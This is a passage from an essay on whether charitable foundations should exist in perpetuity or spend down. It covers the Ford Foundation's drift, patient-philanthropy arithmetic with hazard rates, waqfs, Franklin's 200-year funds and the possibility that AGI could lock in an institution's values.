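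Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, then commissioned a study of how to use the money. In 1950 the trustees adopted its recommendations, which included work on world peace, democracy and education. In 1955 they announced $500 million for private colleges, hospitals and medical schools. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, became the foundation's president in 1966 and expanded its work on civil rights. In 1967 it gave $175,000 to the Cleveland branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, partly to register Black voters, and in 1968 it gave $2.2 million to start the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund. Henry Ford II resigned from the board at the end of 1976. He complained that little in the foundation's work acknowledged that it was "a creature of capitalism".

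Critics see this as a clear case of drift. A writer in Philanthropy Daily lists Henry Ford with Andrew Carnegie, J. Howard Pew and John D. MacArthur as conservatives whose foundations liberals took over. Admirers see the same grants as adaptation, because the trustees were responding to the needs of the 1960s. John D. Rockefeller's lawyer, Starr Murphy, had set out the admirers' standard half a century earlier, when he argued that living men would always be wiser than a man long dead. The two sides can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the foundation drifted, because critics judge the grants by what the founder would have wanted and admirers judge them by what people needed.

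Even the founder's intentions don't settle whether the Ford Foundation drifted. The charter permitted everything Bundy did. Henry Ford would probably have disliked much of it, but Edsel created the foundation, and neither man left detailed instructions. The largest change of direction also came under Edsel's son. It seems fair to call the result drift if Henry Ford's known opinions count, though he did very little to bind the foundation to them.

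The Ford Foundation, however, is a poor example of ossification. In June 2020, it also broke from foundations' usual hoarding by borrowing $1 billion to increase its grants during the pandemic.

### The defence of perpetuity

In his debate with Higgins, Joyce conceded that most American foundations had ignored their donors' purposes, but he denied that time was to blame. Harry John, for instance, lost control of his own foundation while he was still alive, and other foundations strayed almost as soon as they opened. Joyce wanted an explicit statement from donors, modeled on *The Federalist Papers*, the essays that explained and defended the United States Constitution. He thought a well-designed foundation could recover after straying, as he believed the Catholic Church and the US Congress had.

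Harry John's case supports Joyce better than the Church and Congress do, because an endowed foundation doesn't answer to voters or members. Voters brought about the renewal of Congress that Joyce admired when they elected a Republican majority in 1994, and Higgins observes that churches answer to their members.

Joyce's argument about deadlines was stronger. He calculated that a limit of about 90 years, which some reformers favoured, would have let the Ford Foundation operate for another three decades after the mid-1990s, until about now. Even Rosenwald's 25-year limit, counted from Henry Ford's death, would have let it stay open until 1972, after the grants of 1967 and 1968. A deadline limits how long drift can last, but trustees can still drift well before it arrives.

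Mintz and Hagle, two lawyers at the MacArthur Foundation, offer a different defence, intergenerational equity, which is the idea that a foundation should keep the real value of its assets so that later generations benefit as much as the present one. Future problems may be worse than today's, and a foundation that sells investments in a crisis may never recover, since a share that loses half its value has to double to regain its earlier price. They take no side on how much a foundation should spend, but they want its board to decide.

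Mintz and Hagle also cite a study that modelled different payout rates between 1950 and 1998. After 19 years, a foundation that paid out 5 percent was making larger annual grants than one that paid out 6 percent. This is mostly arithmetic. If each foundation pays its grants at the start of the year, then

years until the 5 percent foundation gives more per year = ln(6/5) ÷ ln(0.95/0.94) ≈ 17

whatever the investments earn. By then the slower spender has still given less in total, and the calculation ignores any lasting benefit from the earlier grants. A vaccine that arrives 17 years sooner, for example, saves lives that a larger grant later cannot. The study shows that patience produces larger grants eventually, but the case for waiting also depends on whether those grants will do as much good.

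The law professor Jill Horwitz defends lasting purposes more than lasting institutions. Her *Is the Endowment for Us?* (2026) argues that charity law rightly keeps assets devoted to their stated purposes, even when this threatens the survival of the charity that holds them. She allows exceptions, including when the existence of the purposes themselves or of the charitable sector is in danger. Her 2023 essay gives the reasons in more detail. She argues that a charity's purposes are promises to the public, and that people in charge during a crisis tend to exaggerate how exceptional it is. Managers also like to save their own organisation, even when another could use the money better. If charities could break restrictions at will, donors might not give to charities at all.

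Horwitz wrote in 2023 about charities that provide services, such as universities and hospitals. Grant-making foundations often have more freedom to redirect money, but her point about promises applies to them too. It gives trustees a reason to respect a founder's stated purpose, though it cannot settle a case like Ford's, where the stated purpose was as broad as the public welfare.

### Why famous cases mislead

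Most of the foundations people cite as examples of drift are very large and politically controversial. Nobody has a reason to write about a small foundation that has paid for nurses' training for eighty years. The cited examples therefore show that drift happens, but not how often.

The same bias affects success stories about foundations with closing dates. The Philanthropy Daily writer says the Olin Foundation, which had at most $118 million, was as influential as a foundation four or five times its size because it gave away 18 to 20 percent of its endowment a year. People remember Olin because its law school programmes flourished, whereas a foundation that spent everything on failures would have no staff left to publicise them.

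Donors who choose a closing date may also differ from other donors, for example by picking more urgent causes or trustees who are closer to them. Mintz and Hagle note that living donors have made or heavily influenced most decisions to spend down. If foundations that spend down turn out to be more loyal or energetic, the reason may be that the donor is still involved. Galle avoided much of this problem by comparing each foundation with itself, but his comparison tests the effect of a donor's death, not of a deadline.

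### What donors choose now

Perpetuity is still the most common choice. A 2009 study of nearly 1,100 American family foundations found that 12 percent planned a limited life and 25 percent were undecided (summarised in Philanthropy News Digest's *More Than a Third of Family Foundations Uncertain About Lifespan*). The National Center for Family Philanthropy's first survey, in 2015, found that fewer than 10 percent planned a limited life, but nearly 20 percent of the newest foundations did, according to the philanthropy magazine Alliance. More recently, the Johnson Center reports, fewer than 15 percent of foundation chief executives have said that their foundations will close, and another 19 percent seem open to the idea. These surveys understate how many foundations have chosen a limited life, because those that have already closed cannot respond.

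Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* describes how the Gates Foundation's founders first intended it to be perpetual, then decided that it would close within 20 years of the deaths of its three trustees. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced an earlier closing date, the end of 2045.

People making fortunes from artificial intelligence now face the same decision. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced plans to put 5 percent of its shares in a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the fund's shares would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a $2 trillion valuation, and that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The foundation that controls Anthropic's rival OpenAI holds a stake worth about $130 billion.

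Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* is the transcript of a July 2026 discussion of these fortunes between the political theorist Rob Reich and Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Reich says that wealthy donors he has met, especially in Silicon Valley, want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff. He thinks they can usually manage only two of these, unless they give through organisations that pool donors' money. He also says that anyone who expects AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years has a strong reason to spend now, because there may be fewer needs to meet later.

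Reich worries that the money will sit in donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for making grants. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average, far more than most foundations. Reich answered that an average can hide accounts that pay out almost nothing. Tax data that Galle cites give Reich some support, since about a fifth of the organisations that run such funds paid out less than 1 percent a year. A donor who never meant to create a perpetual fund could still end up with a very old fund by putting off grants.

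Anthropic plans to make its fund a wholly owned limited liability company (LLC) rather than a foundation. Horwitz pointed out in 2023 that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, also an LLC, has no legal duty to use its assets for its stated mission, unlike a charity. If the same is true of Anthropic's fund, its managers will find it easier to adapt than a foundation's trustees would, and also easier to drift.

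## Does the warning defeat patient philanthropy, and what does it say about lock-in?

Donors can also delay giving on purpose. In a 2020 interview, Philip Trammell, then an economist at Oxford University, argued that they should consider waiting longer than a human lifetime (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…*).

Wooster discusses Rosenwald by name, as do Thelin and Trollinger. Trammell's argument comes from economics and effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. He doesn't present it as a reply to Rosenwald, but it bears directly on Rosenwald's advice to spend within a generation.

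### The case for waiting

Trammell's main argument is that a patient philanthropist can do more good by waiting because other investors are impatient. If investments return 6 percent a year after inflation, and helping somebody gets 4 percent more expensive each year because people are growing richer, a philanthropist who cares equally about people whenever they live can do about 2 percent more good for each year of waiting. Investors demand that extra 2 percent for having to wait, because people care more about their pleasures now than later, and more about themselves than about their descendants. Land prices reflect the same impatience. A 100-year lease costs about 90 percent as much as owning the land outright, so the right to the land after the first century costs only about 10 percent of the full price.

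Later donors will also know more. Nobody could have paid for bed nets against malaria two hundred years ago, when doctors didn't know about germs. And it would be a coincidence if money did the most good right now, so a fund that can wait will probably have a better opportunity later.

Rosenwald expected later generations to look after themselves, whereas Trammell thinks most donors already favour the present and people in the distant future get too little. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, modelled patient and impatient donors who support the same cause. In the simplest versions, the impatient donors pay for everything at first and the patient ones do so later. Patient donors don't save forever, because once their fund is large enough, extra money does much less good and they should start spending.

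This weakens Rosenwald's complaint that people go without while money sits in a fund, but only for causes that impatient donors already support. In 1912, for example, few other donors were offering to build schools for Black children in rural Alabama.

### Adding the risk of failure

A hazard rate brings Rosenwald's worry into the sum. Let r be the yearly return after inflation, h the hazard rate, and d the yearly decline in the good that a dollar can do. Waiting t years multiplies the expected good by

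exp((r − h − d) × t)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The fund grows by exp(rt) if it survives, its chance of surviving is exp(−ht), and each dollar keeps exp(−dt) of its power to do good.

Take r = 5 percent, h = 1 percent and d = 0. After 100 years a surviving fund is about 148 times its original size, and it has a 37 percent chance of surviving. The expected value is therefore about 55 times what the donor could have achieved at the start. Other values of h and d give very different answers:

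| Hazard rate (h) | Decline in opportunities (d) | Chance of lasting 100 years | Expected value, as a multiple of giving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 61% | 90 |
| 1% | 0 | 37% | 55 |
| 3% | 0 | 5% | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.7% | 1 |
| 1% | 2% | 37% | 7.4 |
| 1% | 5% | 37% | 0.37 |

On average, waiting does more good than giving now as long as r is greater than h + d. This can be true even when the fund will almost certainly fail. At a hazard rate of 3 percent, 19 funds in 20 disappear within a century, but the average value across all the funds, including those that disappeared, is still seven times the starting amount.

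Setting d at zero favors patience, though. In Trammell's example of impatience, r was 6 percent and d was 4, so waiting a century multiplies the good by only 7.4 before any risk of failure. A hazard rate of 0.5 percent cuts that to 4.5, and a rate of 2 percent eliminates the gain. Trammell accepts that the argument from impatience fails if the hazard rate is higher than the impatience built into interest rates.

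*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard 2025) gives an example in which d is even higher. Good charities can now save a life for $5,500, so $10 billion given today would save about 1.8 million people. Invested at 7 percent for a century, the $10 billion would become $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries are by then as rich as the United States is today, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the money would save fewer than 1.2 million people. In the formula's terms, d is about 7.2 percent and r is about 6.8 percent.

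A commenter, groundsloth, replied that the case for waiting requires only that one large region stay poor. Trammell also replied under Bouchard's post, saying that his argument doesn't rule out giving now being better than waiting 100 years specifically. It implies only that some later date is probably better than now, because people undervalue their own future and their descendants.

Nobody knows what h is. Trammell took what he called a cursory look at institutions of the past thousand years that had fairly clear values and meant to last. They seemed to go about 200 years before they drifted or lost their money, which gives a rate of 0.5 percent a year. Several were religious orders whose founders took vows of poverty but whose successors were living in palaces 200 years later. Galle's findings can't improve the estimate, because they don't measure drift. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic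 discount rate* divides the hazard into existential catastrophe, seizure and value drift, and says that any direct estimate of these risks is speculative.

Trammell thinks this uncertainty favours waiting, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 5 percent, with r at 5 percent and d at zero. The expected multiple after a century is the average of 90 and 1, or about 45, whereas the midpoint rate of 2.75 percent would give only 9.5. *The case for investing to give later* (2020) also favours investing after allowing for drift and seizure. Bouchard objects to basing decisions on numbers that nobody can justify. The objection has some force here because almost all the expected value comes from the possibility that h is very low.

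Ossification raises d, because a charity can be safe and faithful while the good it can do shrinks. Rosenwald's examples of bread and covered wagons were mostly about d. ScotsCare, which helps poor Scots in London, celebrated its 400th anniversary in 2011. Its long life suggests a low hazard rate, but Wiblin wondered whether its funds had outgrown the number of poor Scots there. Narrow, enforceable instructions probably lower h and raise d, while a very broad purpose probably does the opposite.

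### Where the sum breaks down

The formula counts a lost fund as worth nothing, but a fund that has drifted still has its money and may do harm with it. Suppose that every loss is due to drift, and that a drifted fund does k times as much harm as a faithful fund of the same size would do good. With r at 5 percent, h at 1 percent and d at zero, the expected value after 100 years is

148 × (0.37 − 0.63k)

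This falls below zero once k exceeds about 0.58. If a drifted fund does as much harm as a faithful one does good, the expected multiple is about −39 instead of 55. But most foundations that drift probably still do something useful. If they do half as much good as a faithful fund, the expected multiple rises to about 100.

The formula also treats r, h and d as independent. A war or revolution may destroy a fund just when people most need its grants. Howie Lempel, one of Trammell's interviewers, suggested that a fund that owned a large share of the economy would provoke a strong reaction, so its success would raise the hazard rate. Trammell answered that a rich fund could spend more on protecting itself, and that donors could spread their money over many separate funds.

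Spreading the money across several funds helps only if they face different dangers. If ten independent funds each have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one will. If a single revolution would destroy all ten, the chance is still 37 percent.

### The dispute over waqfs

Waqfs, the charitable endowments of Islamic law, are the largest historical test. A founder gave property to serve a fixed purpose forever. Some waqfs supported education across the Ottoman Empire, and others funded projects as small as a soup kitchen in Palestine. Trammell recalled that waqfs came to control somewhere between 10 and 30 percent of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire. Most eventually ended because of expropriation or the First World War.

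Critics of patient philanthropy take this as strong evidence that perpetual funds fail. Islamic law didn't allow a temporary waqf, so the founders can't have intended these closures. The waqfs also had separate managers, property and tasks, and they failed anyway.

Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, answers that the failures were not independent. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that conquerors will seize every waqf in a region. One waqf then has a 0.7 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the founder had split it into a billion tiny waqfs, and one conquest had destroyed them all, a historian counting failures might put the chance of survival below one in a billion, even though the yearly risk was still 0.5 percent.

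Trammell is right about the statistics, since a billion funds destroyed by one conquest are closer to a single observation than to a billion. But the example undermines his suggestion of spreading money over many funds, at least within one country. The example leaves a low hazard rate plausible but provides no evidence for one.

The formula can also make a 0.7 percent chance of survival look misleadingly attractive. At 5 percent a year, one dollar in a surviving fund would grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ in 1,000 years, to far more than the value of everything people now own. Returns would have to fall long before then, so the formula is unreliable over millennia.

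### Franklin's 200-year funds

Benjamin Franklin tried something close to patient philanthropy. In 1789 he added two gifts of £1,000 to his will, one for Boston and one for Philadelphia. American History's *Ben Franklin’s Gift That Keeps On Giving* (2009) puts this at roughly $100,000 in 2008 money. The cities had to lend the money at 5 percent interest to married men under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship and wanted to start a business. The trusts were to last 200 years.

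If each of Franklin's funds had grown by 5 percent a year after inflation, it would have reached about $1.7 billion in 2008 money. When the trusts ended in 1990, Boston's held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, or roughly $8 million and $3 million in 2008 money. They had grown by around 2 percent a year after inflation. The investments returned somewhat more than this, because the growth figure leaves out the money spent after the first century, when Franklin had told both cities to spend much of what they had. But his terms also limited growth, since loans at 5 percent can never earn more than 5 percent before inflation and bad debts.

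The money outlasted its original purpose, because apprenticeship declined as factories replaced workshops. By 1929 Rosenwald could list the loans among charities that no longer made sense. Boston's money eventually went to a technical college that the fund had helped to create, and Philadelphia chose scholarships. Franklin had specified neither use, but both were close to his broader wish to help young people advance.

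Trammell counts Franklin's funds as a partial success, which seems fair. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, a fund has only a 14 percent chance of lasting 200 years, and both of Franklin's did. But two funds in one country are a small sample, and people still discuss them partly because they survived. Rosenwald was right that the funds' purpose would become obsolete, but the cities found useful replacements.

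### A modern fund, and the law

In January 2020, Founders Pledge (2020), a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away money, proposed a fund that might invest for centuries or millennia. The fund would make a grant only if there was a strong case that the grant would do more good than keeping the money invested. It opened in late 2021 with $1 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*.

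The proposal tried to guard against both value drift and rigidity. Its draft objective was to benefit all sentient beings as much as possible, wherever and whenever they exist. It deliberately didn't mention investing, so that trustees could change strategy. A careful process for choosing successors would protect the fund's values. At the launch, Founders Pledge held the fund as a special trust within its British charity, under a committee of people who knew about the timing of giving. Founders Pledge plans to make the fund independent once the fund reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million. Founders Pledge still offers the fund, which it now calls "Humanity's emergency fund".

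This design largely addresses Rosenwald's complaint about obsolete purposes, but not his complaint about hoarding. A trustee waiting for an exceptional opportunity and one who simply likes looking after a large fund behave the same way, possibly for centuries. A purpose this broad also gives a court very little to enforce. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Fund Wants to Embrace "Patient Philanthropy." Isn't That Already the Norm?* asks whether the world needs more wealth "squirreled away".

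Changing the trustees often is only a partial remedy. Rosenwald's six-year limit gave them less time to grow stale, but every new appointment is another chance for values to drift. The philosopher Will MacAskill has suggested replacing one committee member at a time, which would make a sudden change of direction harder, though not a gradual one.

The law could also limit patient philanthropy. Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad for the claim that it is illegal in most Western democracies. This is too strong for the United States, where the payout rule allows perpetual foundations but removes most of the compounding that Trammell's case depends on. Trammell said that charitable trusts in Britain and America are exempt from the rule, although American tax law treats many such trusts as private foundations. He also mentioned a failed British proposal for a 5 percent rule.

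Bouchard thinks governments would almost certainly ban patient foundations that tried to accumulate as much wealth as simple extrapolation implies. Galle objects to the public subsidy because donors can usually take a full tax deduction immediately, however long the foundation waits to spend their money.

### If nothing could drift

Drift is a loss only if the founder was right. Wiblin gave the example of the Rhodes scholarships, whose original terms excluded women. Keeping to those terms would have been worse than changing them. Every safeguard against drift therefore also makes it harder to correct the founder's mistakes. Trammell says that a donor who was completely certain of a simple moral theory could write it into the fund's charter and make it easy for people to sue trustees who departed from it, but he isn't sure that anyone should be so confident.

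Advanced AI could change both how long donors should wait and how firmly they can bind their successors. Trammell agrees that donors who expect AI to transform the world soon have strong reason to spend now. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss a case for holding most of the money until AI is rapidly accelerating progress, when investments might have grown 10 to 100 times. They think the case is much weaker for small donors. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, a ten-year wait leaves about a 90 percent chance of survival, so drift matters less than over centuries. They still consider handing the money irrevocably to independent foundations with binding constitutions, in case the donors themselves change.

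Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep an institution's goals fixed for millions or perhaps trillions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They are mainly concerned with institutions powerful enough to govern the world, but their argument also bears on Rosenwald's case against perpetual foundations.

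Their argument starts with memory. A written charter preserves very little of what its founder thought, but an AI system could store far more, possibly even a copy of the founder's mind, and apply the founder's values to situations the founder never imagined. Error-correcting codes and copies in many places would protect the record from damage.

The institution would also need staff who kept to those values. The values of AI systems might drift as they learned, so the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier version, test them in simulations and have fresh copies check their decisions. It could also have several copies vote. If each of five copies independently makes a mistake one time in ten, the majority is wrong less than one time in a hundred. As with the waqfs, voting gives no protection if all the copies share the same flaw.

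Finally, the institution would have to survive attack. Finnveden and colleagues' claim about millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. They argue that such an institution is feasible but don't claim that anyone is likely to build one. They are less certain about keeping AI systems loyal than about storing values or resisting attack. *Weak point in “most important century”* calls lock-in one of the weakest points in its author's case that this century could shape the very long-term future.

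Reliable AI trustees would ease Rosenwald's worry about foundations hoarding money, since they would have no salaries or positions to protect. They would also reduce the risk of betrayal that later donors such as Olin feared. They might help with obsolete purposes too. At Sailors' Snug Harbor, for example, trustees could have used a detailed record of Randall's values to help decide what to do with the surplus. But AI trustees wouldn't protect an ordinary foundation from a government that wanted its money.

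They would make the problem Rosenwald worried about, old fortunes influencing later generations, much worse. Human trustees eventually die, and their successors can reinterpret a foolish instruction. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution determined to prevent drift could refuse even to consider new philosophical arguments.

They also describe a less rigid kind of stability, in which an institution resists every change except those from sources its founders approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Rosenwald's instructions were a little like this, because he fixed the closing date and left most other decisions to living trustees. A donor who agreed with him could use the same technology to make sure a foundation closed on time.
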